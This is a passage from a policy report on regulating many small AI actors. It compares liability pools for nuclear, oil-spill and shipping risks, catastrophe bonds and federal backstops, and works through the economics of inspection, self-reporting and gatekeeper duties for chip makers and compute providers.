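A pool also makes losses more predictable. Suppose 1,000 small AI firms each have a 1% chance a year of causing $1 million of ordinary harm, such as wiping a client's records. On average, ten will do so each year. If every firm pays in $20,000, the fund can cover 20 such accidents, and it will run short in fewer than one year in 500. A firm on its own would need to keep $1 million in reserve.

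### What happens to care

A member of a pool doesn't pay the full cost of the harm it does, so it has less reason to avoid that harm. Insurers call this moral hazard. In the example, each firm's expected harm is $10,000 a year. A firm that halved it would lower the pool's average cost per member by only $5. Without the pool, it would save $5,000, provided it had enough money to pay for an accident.

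Insurers can fight moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the member, charging risky members more, inspecting them, or refusing to cover anyone who ignores safety standards, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that whether these measures prevent more harm than the insurance encourages depends a good deal on how careful members were before they had insurance. Insurance can make a rich company that expects to pay for its accidents much less careful, but it has less effect on a judgment-proof firm, because the threat of a lawsuit hardly affected that firm in the first place. Moral hazard is therefore a weaker objection to a pool of small AI actors than it first seems.

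An insurer may also pay for precautions that no single member would buy. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. A company that insures the whole street has reason to count that wider benefit, while the owner has little. Similarly, an AI pool might develop a test that detects when fine-tuning has accidentally broken a model's safeguards, and give it to every member.

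Members also have some reason to watch one another, though that reason weakens as the pool grows. If ten members share a $50 million loss, each pays $5 million and will probably want to know how the others work. In a pool of 2,000, each pays $25,000 and no member will inspect 1,999 others for that, so a large pool needs paid inspectors.

A liability pool also needs to keep its careful members. If everyone pays the same fee, the safest firms get the worst deal and may leave. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, would prevent this by making membership compulsory for firms above a certain size.

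### A charge on every reactor

Pools already cover nuclear accidents, oil spills and shipping:

| Pool | Who pays | How much | When | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Reactor operators | Premiums for $500 million of cover per site, then up to $158 million per reactor | Premiums yearly, the rest after an accident | Reactors under 100 megawatts, from the second charge |
| Oil spill funds | Companies that receive oil by sea | About 2.4 pence a tonne in March 2026 | Most years, with extra charges after large spills | Companies that receive 150,000 tonnes a year or less |
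| Shipowners' clubs | Shipowners | Each club bears the first $10 million of a claim, and all clubs share the next $90 million | In advance, and again after very large claims | Tankers with 2,000 tonnes of oil or less need no insurance under the oil spill treaty |

Congress created the nuclear pool with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, sites with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million each for private insurance in 2025. If an accident costs more than $500 million, the operators of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess equally, which could raise another $15 billion. American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies, sells the private insurance and administers the pool.

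Operators owe the shared charge only after an accident, so nobody has to estimate the chance of a meltdown to set it. The charge also gives operators good reason to care how their competitors run their plants, because one operator's mistake could cost every other operator $158 million per reactor.

Reactor operators have never had to pay into the shared pool. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that claims from an accident have never exceeded the private insurance. The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and cost insurers about $71 million. The insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, but the lawsuits continued until 2003.

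If a much worse accident required the full charge, collecting it would take more than six years, because an operator pays at most $24.7 million a year per reactor. With a 5% surcharge, the two layers come to about $16.3 billion, and Congress would decide whether victims got anything beyond that. The Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public, while the Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics regard the limit as a subsidy because operators don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

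The exemption for small reactors has a familiar weakness, which is that it depends on the size of each reactor rather than the whole plant. NuScale, an American company, has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Six would produce 462 megawatts together, but the plant would owe nothing to the shared layer because each reactor is under 100 megawatts. A single policy of at most $74 million would cover all six, and the federal government would pay for further damage up to a total of $560 million. A plant with six reactors of 120 megawatts each would count as one large reactor and could owe $165.9 million after somebody else's accident.

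### A levy on oil deliveries

The oil spill funds combine an exemption, a levy and a pool. The *Explanatory Note* (2025) from IOPC Funds, which runs them, describes three layers of compensation. The tanker's owner pays first, usually even if it did nothing wrong, up to a limit that ranges from about $6 million for a small ship to $119 million for the largest. If that isn't enough, or the owner can't pay, the 1992 Fund can bring the total to about $270 million. A Supplementary Fund can raise the total to about $1 billion in the 33 countries that have joined it, though no spill has yet needed it.

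The companies that receive the oil pay for both funds. For March 2026, IOPC Funds charged them £34.5 million, of which £8 million was for administration and smaller claims and £26.5 million was for three particular spills. A company that received just over 150,000 tonnes in each of the relevant years would owe about £3,500, and one that received 10 million tonnes would owe about £236,000. Collecting even less from still smaller companies would hardly be worth the effort. But governments must report smaller deliveries to subsidiaries and companies under common control, which makes it harder for a large receiver to avoid the levy by splitting up.

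After a large spill, each company's share of the bill depends on how much oil it received in the year before the accident, so it can't pay less by cutting deliveries afterwards. Any surplus is returned to the companies. They contributed £118 million after the Erika tanker spill in 1999 and later got back £51.2 million.

The levy does little for safety, because a company that hires well-maintained tankers pays the same per tonne as one that hires the cheapest. The incentive to be careful comes mostly from the shipowner's own liability. Shipowners have also volunteered to reimburse the funds for part of their payouts, including half of any payment from the Supplementary Fund, so that the oil companies don't bear all of the extra cost.

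Victims of oil pollution must prove that it came from a ship built to carry oil in bulk, but the rule as written doesn't require them to prove which ship. A similar rule would be useful for AI because victims of an attack that used one of 2,000 uncensored models could claim from a fund without finding out whose model it was.

### Shipowners who insure one another

Twelve main clubs owned by shipowners now provide liability insurance for more than 90% of large commercial ships. Shipowners formed the first club in 1855, according to Afroze, after a new British law exposed them to claims that ordinary insurers didn't want to cover. A club makes no profit, and shipowners sit on its board. It can raise a member's fees or refuse to cover a ship if the owner neglects safety or crew training.

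Refusal is a serious threat because a tanker without this insurance can unload at almost no major oil port. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recounts how the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012, and most of the world's tankers stopped carrying it. A hobbyist needs no insurance certificate to upload a model, so an AI club would have no such power over hobbyists unless a law or a hosting site gave it that power.

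The clubs pool their larger claims. For 2026/27, each club still bears the first $10 million of a claim itself, according to Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025). All the clubs share the next $90 million under a long-standing arrangement of the International Group of P&I Clubs, and they jointly buy insurance for the part of a claim above $100 million. The UK P&I Club's *Circular 22.25* puts the top of the main insurance programme at $2.35 billion, with a further $1 billion of cover above that.

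This arrangement avoids some of the problems of large pools. A shipowner doesn't have to monitor thousands of others, because its club does that, and the club has a reason to do it properly because it pays the first $10 million of a claim. Each club also pays a noticeable part of the others' large claims. Two thousand small AI actors might do better in 20 clubs of 100 than in one big fund.

### Two thousand members and a trillion dollars

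Suppose the 2,000 imaginary actors form a pool and each can pay $250,000 after a disaster. Together they would raise $500 million, which would cover 0.05% of a $1 trillion loss, or 50 cents of every $1,000 lost.

Richer members would help, but the pool would still cover only a small part of the loss. The nuclear pool's $16.3 billion would cover 1.6% of it, and the shipowners' $3.35 billion about 0.3%. If the ten largest AI companies put in $10 billion each, the pool would cover about a tenth. A government would have to fund most of the top layer, or most of the victims would get very little. That money would come largely from taxpayers, many of whom would be victims themselves.

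A pool of small actors could still pay for lesser harms. Its $500 million would cover five attacks on hospitals costing $100 million each. For a catastrophe, its main use would be to make members more careful beforehand, and its size would affect how well it did that.

A member with $250,000 and a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of causing the catastrophe has an expected loss of $1.25 a year if it is liable alone. The pool would lose all $500 million, so its expected loss from the same risk is $2,500 a year. This gives the pool 2,000 times as much financial reason to reduce the risk. If an inspection halved the risk for less than $1,250 a year, the pool would save money on average by paying for it.

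But halving the risk cost $100,000 a year in the earlier example, far more than the pool would save, so the pool is judgment-proof as well.

So it makes sense for whoever funds the top layer to set the safety conditions. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest that a government that promised to cover the worst AI losses could ask for security measures, transparency and premiums in return. Their proposal is meant for large developers, but a government could offer the same terms to a pool of small ones if the pool inspected its members and expelled those that failed. Such a pool would be mostly an inspection service, with a modest insurance fund. It could also act as the shared testing service suggested earlier for small labs.

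The $100,000 precaution would still be too expensive for many members. A law could make it a condition of membership anyway. If all 2,000 members took the precaution, it would cost $200 million in total and prevent about $5 billion of expected harm a year. But some members would close, and people who publish under a username might never join.

### What insurers cover now

More than 60 ordinary insurers have filed to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. According to CSIS, The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose its cover because an opponent's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint. Insurers may not all use the exclusions that regulators approve, and AIG has no current plans to use its own.

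Most existing insurance cover for AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) is accidental. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to these agents came from policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers had charged nothing for that risk.

A few specialists sell AI insurance, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover. The specialists' policies are for businesses and mostly cover everyday failures such as false information or poor performance. A lab like Arcee could perhaps buy one, but this market has little for a hobbyist who gives models away.

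### Mutuals, bonds and a federal backstop

Trout's 2025 article recommends a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for a few major AI developers. A law would require them to insure against catastrophes and bar them from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout prefers this to a broad mandate covering many firms and routine harms, because five or ten companies can watch one another, much as reactor operators do, and a single specialised insurer wouldn't have to compete by offering the laxest terms. The proposal leaves out small contributors, so it is mainly relevant here as a possible source of money for the layer above them.

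Trout and colleagues suggest adopting some features of nuclear law. Developers could be liable for certain catastrophes without proof of carelessness, and if one couldn't pay, the rest of the industry would owe the remainder. A law could also limit victims to suing one designated company, which would simplify insurance. If that company were the original developer, victims couldn't sue a hobbyist who removed the model's safeguards. The developer could still try to recover its money from the hobbyist, but would seldom get much.

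Afroze's proposal comes closer to a pool of many members, with separate funds for finance, health care and human resources. Companies that sell or use AI systems would have to join above a certain volume, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year. Safer members would pay less. Victims wouldn't have to prove fault, and the pool could later recover its costs from a member that had broken the rules. Each fund would bear claims up to $50 million, all the funds would share the next $450 million, and outside insurers would cover anything larger.

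In theory, this design deals well with moral hazard. But membership depends on the number of decisions made about job applicants and borrowers, and most of the design's examples are harms such as biased hiring. The ten-person firm with a protein-design model makes no such decisions, so it would not be a member.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version in which a developer sets up a separate company that sells bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. The developer pays the investors interest every year. If a specified kind of catastrophe occurs, the proceeds go towards the damage and the investors lose that money.

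The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that for taking such an uncertain risk. The developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% a year. If five large companies each spent $10 million a year, or $50 million in all, they could support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. The 2,000 small actors could support the same amount by paying $25,000 a year each, which would at best double their pool.

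The idea's main attraction is that each developer's payments would rise or fall with an independent safety rating. But someone would have to produce a reliable rating, and as Trout and colleagues point out, selling a bond doesn't remove the need for costly risk assessment. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market. A bond triggered by industry-wide losses above a set level would suit small developers because it avoids arguments about whose model was responsible. But AI Frontiers concedes that this trigger could weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

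For losses too large for any of these, CSIS proposes a federal backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also uses that law as its model. Under the CSIS plan, private insurance would pay first, then an industry pool, then the government. The government would start by collecting data on AI incidents and mapping what insurers exclude, so that Congress would know what it was promising to cover.

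CSIS also notes limits to the nuclear comparison. The United States has about a hundred reactors in known places with one regulator, while companies have built AI into millions of business processes. If a widely used model failed, an official would have to decide which losses counted as one catastrophe. That would be even harder with a few thousand modified models in circulation.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry about uninsurable AI is exaggerated, because a specialist market will grow as one did for hacking. CSIS replies that if they are right, the government backstop for the worst losses will never pay out and so will cost nothing. But the promise of a backstop can make companies less careful even if the government never pays, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme has had this effect.

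### Missing data and shared models

Insurers normally set premiums from past losses, but there has been no AI catastrophe. Trout and colleagues would instead test each system, much as cyber insurers can hire people to try to break into a customer's network. Tests could plausibly show that one member is riskier than another, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a premium should be $2,500 or $250,000. Charging members after the event, as the nuclear pool does, avoids that problem, but it works only if the members can still be found and have money, so a pool of small actors would probably have to collect deposits in advance.

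Insurers may also fail to use what they could learn. CSIS cites a 2025 study of cyber insurance by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover while doing little to improve their customers' security. CSIS blames the lack of independent checks and shared incident data, and proposes setting up both for AI from the start. This diagnosis seems reasonable, but competing insurers would still be tempted to win customers by requiring fewer precautions. A compulsory mutual would have less need to compete in this way.

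Shared base models are a harder problem. In the opening example, 1,000 firms paid $20,000 each, and their $20 million fund almost never ran short because the firms were assumed to fail independently. If they all build on the same model and fail together, the fund pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and receives 1,000 claims at once in the other year. It then needs $1 billion, fifty times what it has, even though the average yearly loss is unchanged.

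This is a realistic worry, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at one of these suppliers until someone can model those losses better. That would protect the pool, but victims of such failures would get no compensation from it. A pool could recruit members that use different base models, or ask the suppliers to pay for the shared part of the risk. But the supplier of an open-weight model may get no revenue from the people whose losses it would cover.

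No insurer can pay claims after human extinction, and the prospect of liability for extinction can't deter a company, since nobody would be left to sue it. Trout and colleagues accept this, but think that insuring smaller disasters with the same causes could still make extinction less likely. If poor security could lead both to a $1 billion theft and to an AI system that nobody can control, an insurer that requires better security to prevent the theft reduces both risks. The argument is weaker for a free biological model, which might cause no insured losses before somebody uses it to start a pandemic.

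## What does it cost to enforce rules on many small actors?

Levies, lawsuits and pools all work poorly on actors who can't pay for the harm they might do. Safety rules partly avoid this problem, because a regulator can punish a lab for skipping a test without waiting for a disaster. But the regulator has to find the lab, notice the missing test and impose the punishment. With thousands of small contributors, that work may cost more than the rule is worth.

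### A 2% chance of inspection

Economists usually assume that people obey a rule when breaking it would cost them more on average, an approach that Gary Becker set out in 1968. If *q* is the yearly chance of getting caught, *F* is the penalty and *C* is the yearly cost of complying, an actor complies when

*q* × *F* > *C*

Suppose a fine-tuner's company has $500,000 in assets, and a new law requires it to spend $50,000 a year on testing. Inspectors visit 2% of such companies each year and never miss a violation. The company can't lose more than it has, so the expected penalty is at most 2% of $500,000, or $10,000. Ignoring the law saves it at least $40,000 a year on average.

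A bigger fine wouldn't change this. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $500,000 couldn't pay most of a €15 million fine.

A cheaper duty or a higher chance of inspection would help. This table shows how high the yearly chance of getting caught has to be before compliance becomes the cheaper choice:

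| Yearly cost of the duty | Company with $500,000 | Hobbyist with $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 10% | Impossible |
| $10,000 | 2% | 50% |
| $2,000 | 0.4% | 10% |
| $200 | 0.04% | 1% |

The regulator could also threaten penalties other than fines. A fine that bankrupts a company doesn't stop its owner from starting another one, but a ban on the owner might. If the owner expects to earn $3 million from future work in the field, a 2% chance of a ban is an expected loss of $60,000, which is enough to make complying with the $50,000 duty worthwhile. A ban has much less effect on a hobbyist, who can open a new account in minutes. The threat of prison would frighten nearly anyone, but few legislatures would want to jail people for failing to test a model.

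In the simple model, doubling the chance of getting caught has the same effect as doubling the fine, until the fine takes everything the offender owns. But Curl and Rozenshtein cite a review of research on crime which found that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. They suggest that money for detection may do more good than higher penalties, and they add that well-publicised cases can make punishment seem more likely. The European Commission opened proceedings against X and others soon after the EU's rules for very large online platforms began to apply in 2023. None led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they made platforms take the rules more seriously. Publicity may work less well on hobbyists, who may never hear of such cases, than on large companies, which employ lawyers to follow them.

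A regulator with few inspectors can also concentrate its visits on companies with bad records. Suppose it oversees 2,000 companies like the fine-tuner's and has enough staff for 40 visits a year. If it spreads the visits evenly, each company faces a 2% chance of inspection and none has a financial reason to comply. If it makes 24 of the visits to 200 companies with bad records, those companies face a 12% chance and an expected penalty of $60,000, so they comply, though the other 1,800 still don't. The economist Winston Harrington showed in 1988 that a regulator can do better still by moving companies between the two groups according to how they behave, because companies in the lightly inspected group then have a reason to stay there. He was trying to explain why many American firms obeyed pollution rules despite rare inspections and small fines.

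### Finding, measuring, checking and punishing

Enforcement cost has four parts. A regulator has to find the actors, measure what they do, check what they report and punish the ones who break the rules. Which part is hardest depends on the actor:

| Actor | Hardest part | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small lab, such as Arcee | Measuring | It has an address and assets, but testing what its models can do takes experts and time |
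| Anonymous fine-tuner | Finding | The model is public, but its maker is only a username |
| Fine-tuner abroad | Punishing | A court may know the name and still be unable to collect |
| Chip provider, such as Lintasarta | Checking | Its bills show chip-hours but not what customers did with them |
| Firm with a protein-design model | Measuring | Showing that a design works may take a laboratory, and may be dangerous |

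Open-weight models are easier to measure than factories, because an inspector can download and test them without permission. But a test only identifies a bad file, so the regulator still doesn't know whom to fine, even if the hosting site removes the file.

Curl and Rozenshtein write that ordinary legal enforcement needs identifiable defendants within reach of a court. They expect direct regulation to be impractical in a fragmented industry, which pushes governments towards liability or towards regulating the few suppliers that everyone uses. They also warn that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than no rule, because it burdens careful people while careless ones ignore it, and the public believes that somebody is in charge. That seems a serious risk with fine-tuners, because the ones who publish under their own names are probably not the ones a regulator most wants to reach.

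### Income that somebody else reports

Tax collectors deal with far more small actors than any AI regulator would, and they do it mostly by getting information from third parties. American employers report each worker's pay to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and withhold the tax. The IRS estimates that people misreport only about 1% of this income. The rate is about 6% for income that third parties report without withholding tax, such as interest and dividends, 15% for income that is partially reported, and about 55% for income with little or no reporting, such as the earnings of many self-employed people. These estimates come largely from audits of a random sample of returns, adjusted for income that auditors miss.

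These figures alone don't prove that reporting causes honesty, since people who want to cheat may choose to work for themselves. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment that helps address this problem. The researchers arranged thorough audits for a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero for income that a third party reported and substantial for income that people reported themselves. The next year, the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection of people. The letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was almost no evasion to correct.

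For AI, the closest equivalent of an employer is a hosting site or a compute provider. A site could send a regulator a list of popular models and the accounts behind them at little cost. But the site knows only that somebody uploaded a file, which is much less than an employer knows about the wages it paid. The tax system also works partly because employers deduct wages as an expense, which gives them a reason to report wages in full. A hosting site gains nothing by reporting its users and may lose some of them to a rival that doesn't.

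### More visits, or better ones

Small polluters often get less attention from inspectors, and sometimes do more damage as a result. Besides the American evidence on rarely inspected plants, Kaplow cites a 2014 study by Jiang, Lin and Lin on the importance of pollution from small Chinese manufacturers, which had faced lighter regulation. In 2015 China decided to close small businesses that caused far more than their share of water pollution. Closing businesses is one way to save on inspections. Ordinary rules can also reduce pollution by forcing firms to close. Another study Kaplow cites found that regulation of American chlorine makers cut pollution mainly by driving out those with the dirtiest technology.

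*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 960 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Inspections were roughly doubled at a random half of the plants, and those plants complied only slightly more. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited the plants it thought dirtiest up to ten times a year and half of the plants less than once. The paper estimates that an inspection the regulator chose to make reduced pollution about three times as much as a random one.

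This is a fairly strong argument against relying on random audits of AI developers, though the Gujarat officials had local knowledge that an AI regulator would lack at first. Random audits are still useful because they show how many people break a rule, which is how the IRS uses them, and because nobody can avoid one by looking harmless. A sensible regulator would probably audit a few developers at random and use the results to decide which others to audit.

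The EU already has a mild version of targeting. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose models can expect more trust from the Commission and fewer requests for information than those that don't.

### One permit for 70,000 ships

The American Clean Water Act requires a permit for every pipe, ditch or other "point source" that discharges pollution into protected waters. In the 1970s the EPA tried to exempt several kinds of source, including many small feedlots, because it couldn't write so many permits. A federal appeals court ruled in 1977 that the agency had no power to exempt them. The judges suggested that it could instead write one permit, now called a general permit, for a class of similar sources.

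The EPA later used a general permit for ships, after courts struck down an exemption for their routine discharges. The first such permit took effect in 2008-09, covered roughly 70,000 vessels, and set standard terms for discharges such as ballast water and deck runoff. Larger vessels, broadly those of 300 gross tons or more, had to file a notice, while most smaller ones were covered automatically. When the EPA set its threshold for greenhouse gases, general permits were also among the simpler methods it hoped to use.

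A general permit saves most of the cost of writing and reviewing permits, but none of the cost of checking compliance. It also suits sources that are alike, so a chemical plant doesn't get the permit written for fishing boats. A general permit for fine-tuners might require them to run a standard safeguard test before publishing and to withhold any model that fails. That could work for someone who adapts a chatbot to medical notes, but a protein-design firm poses different risks and would need its own terms.

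The notice that comes with such a permit is a kind of registration, and New York already requires something similar of large developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that a large frontier developer must file a statement every two years with its business names, its addresses and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. A simpler filing for small developers might take each of them a couple of hundred dollars' worth of time, and by the earlier table even a small chance of getting caught would then be enough to make filing worthwhile.

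The table does not count the loss of anonymity. Somebody who publishes uncensored models under a username may object mainly to giving a real name, so a form that costs $200 to complete may deter them as much as one that costs $20,000. The register would therefore consist mostly of universities and start-ups. It would still have some use, because a regulator that learned of a dangerous flaw in a popular base model would know whom to warn.

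### Rewards for owning up

A regulator can save money if offenders report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell worked out the theory in a 1994 paper. The fine-tuner in our example faces an expected penalty of $10,000 if it keeps quiet about a violation. If the regulator charges $9,000 to anyone who confesses, the company does better by confessing, and the regulator no longer has to investigate it. Deterrence barely changes, because $9,000 is close to the penalty the company already expected.

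The weakness of the reward is that it works only because of the threat of inspection. By the same arithmetic, at a 2% chance of inspection the company will confess only if the total cost of doing so, including repairs and lawyers, is less than $10,000, and if inspections stopped it would never confess.

Since 1995, the EPA has waived much of the penalty for companies that find a pollution violation through their own audits, report it promptly and fix it, but it can still recover whatever they saved by breaking the rule. Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if they would get immunity from prosecution.

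AI laws have also started to require incident reports, with penalties for failing to report. New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days. The duty costs almost nothing in a year without incidents, but applying it to small contributors would produce almost no information. New York's law lists four kinds of incident, and three of them involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. A fine-tuner would rarely know about such harm, because people run the downloaded model on their own machines.

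Regulators can get reports from other people too. The EU's AI Office has opened separate channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The whistleblower channel could be valuable at a company with a thousand employees, but a hobbyist working alone has no colleagues to report them.

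### The regulators of 2026

The largest body with AI enforcement as its main job is probably the EU's AI Office, which on August 2, 2026 gained the power to demand documents, test models and seek fines. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. That unit and the one for regulation and compliance have 71 staff between them, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

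The cost in money is harder to establish. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half the initial budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times article that found staff and budget limits have already hampered enforcement.

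The American states have much less. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported in August that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight posts and $2 million a year to enforce SB 53, and couldn't cover the cost without new funding. That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, which sent incident reports to the Attorney General. The final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, so the actual cost may differ.

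New York is still staffing its AI oversight office, which got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the state's Attorney General created a separate unit to enforce AI laws. Large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

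These bodies mostly deal with large developers, and few small contributors have serious duties for them to enforce. Suppose a legislature made California's eight people responsible for policing the roughly 1,800 Hugging Face accounts that publish uncensored models or copies of them. If each person worked 45 weeks a year and a case took two weeks, they could handle 180 cases a year, or 10% of the accounts, at about $11,000 a case. That rate is just high enough to make a $50,000 duty worth obeying for the fine-tuner with $500,000. If tracing an anonymous owner stretched each case to ten weeks, they could handle only 36 cases, and the share would fall back to 2%.

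The true rate would be lower, since some of the eight are legal secretaries and IT specialists, and they would have other work. Still, the number of accounts seems a smaller obstacle than identifying their owners. Focusing on the 25 or so busiest accounts would help, because they publish a large share of the models and copies. A team of eight could investigate all of these in a year, even at ten weeks each. But many of the owners might live in other countries, and by then other people would have saved the files.

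## Could a few firms upstream be regulated in place of the many?

A government can tax the carbon dioxide from cars without inspecting the cars, by taxing oil refineries instead. *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2009) counts about 146 refineries in the United States, compared with 247 million registered motor vehicles. The taxed refineries charge more for petrol, so drivers pay for their emissions.

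Production of other fuels is also concentrated. The United States had almost 450,000 gas wells, but 500 operators produced more than 93% of the gas, and about 1,400 mines produced nearly all the coal Americans used. Metcalf and Weisbach concluded that a tax collected at fewer than 3,000 points could cover 80% of American greenhouse gas emissions, and close to 90% at modest extra cost. They would stop adding sources once the cost of including another exceeded the benefit, much as De Cara and colleagues did with European farms.

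Upstream regulation of this kind suits carbon because a litre of petrol releases the same amount of carbon whoever burns it, so a tax on fuel is nearly as accurate as a tax on exhaust. The main exceptions are oil that isn't burned, such as the part that becomes asphalt, and carbon that is captured and stored, and a government can give credits for both. Even so, no carbon pricing scheme in 2009 collected this far upstream. The EU's scheme, for example, covered power plants and large industrial users of fuel.

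AI has no such fixed ratio between input and harm. The same chip can train a translation model or strip the safeguards from another model, and the same model can help a nurse or a poisoner. A tax or ban on chips or models would fall on safe and dangerous uses alike. Curl and Rozenshtein treat it as a general rule that interventions get blunter the further upstream a government acts. A more precise intervention would require AI suppliers, unlike refineries, to tell dangerous customers from harmless ones or make their products harder to misuse.

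### When a supplier should answer for its customers

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for others' misconduct that they could have disrupted by refusing to cooperate. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are typical examples.

*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) lists Kraakman's four conditions for making gatekeepers liable for others' misconduct. First, practicable penalties fail to deter serious misconduct. Second, the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent the misconduct. Third, the gatekeeper can prevent it reliably, even when wrongdoers can look for another supplier. Fourth, the law can make the gatekeeper detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the costs to innocent customers.

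Small contributors to AI risk fit the conditions on penalties and incentives fairly well. Fines do little to deter a fine-tuner who has few assets or is known only by a username, and a supplier bears almost none of the cost if a customer causes a catastrophe. Reliability and cost are harder, and they depend on the supplier:

| Supplier | What it can see | What it can stop | How a bad actor gets round it |
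|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Who buys its chips | A sale | Rents chips, or buys them second-hand or from another maker |
| Compute provider | Who is paying, for how many chips and for how long | A job that is already running | Moves to another provider or uses a home computer |
| Developer that publishes weights | How its own model behaves in tests | The release | Uses an older copy or somebody else's model |
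| Hosting site | Files, accounts and download counts | Downloads from its own site | Shares the file elsewhere |

### Chip makers

Nvidia has between 80% and 95% of the market for AI chip design. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a type of machine that leading chip factories need. A buyer these companies refuse has few alternatives. Chips also can't be copied like software, and each can perform only a limited number of operations per second.

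But a chip maker knows little about what happens after a sale. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since late 2022, mostly by deciding which countries may buy them. As Curl and Rozenshtein point out, this approach constrains medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development. It may also push customers to find ways to use fewer chips, and they suggest that DeepSeek's efficient models may partly result from the controls. The policy has also been unstable. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China after all.

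Researchers have proposed building parts into chips so that a regulator could verify large training runs. The idea needs more work, and it would do little about small contributors. Chips people already own would lack the new parts, and Puri estimates that a single older chip was enough for most of the criminal campaigns he studied.

### Compute providers

A compute provider can see much more than a chip maker, because it bills customers for what they use. It can also act faster. Curl and Rozenshtein compare it to a bank freezing an account, whereas an export restriction takes time to disrupt a business.

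Whether a provider would notice a job depends on its size. Arcee's training run used 2,048 chips for 33 days, or about 1.6 million chip-hours, which no provider could miss. The hobbyist's fine-tuning on crime fiction took about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP. If one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice, it would finish that job in less than seven minutes. Even a hundred attempts would take only about 11 hours. To tell this job from any other, the provider would have to look at the customer's data, which could expose trade secrets and private information.

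Most proposals therefore ask providers to check who their customers are, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. President Trump issued an order on such checks for cloud providers in January 2021, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI would have added a duty to tell the government when foreign customers used more than a certain amount of computing power. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers and their customers report on the development of leading models, including the results of safety tests.

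Little of this has become settled law. Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, and in March 2026 Curl and Rozenshtein described customer-identification requirements as "in flux". They listed the 2024 reporting rule as only a proposal and government licences for large training runs as speculative. Today's AI laws put no duties on compute providers.

### The small provider as gate and weak point

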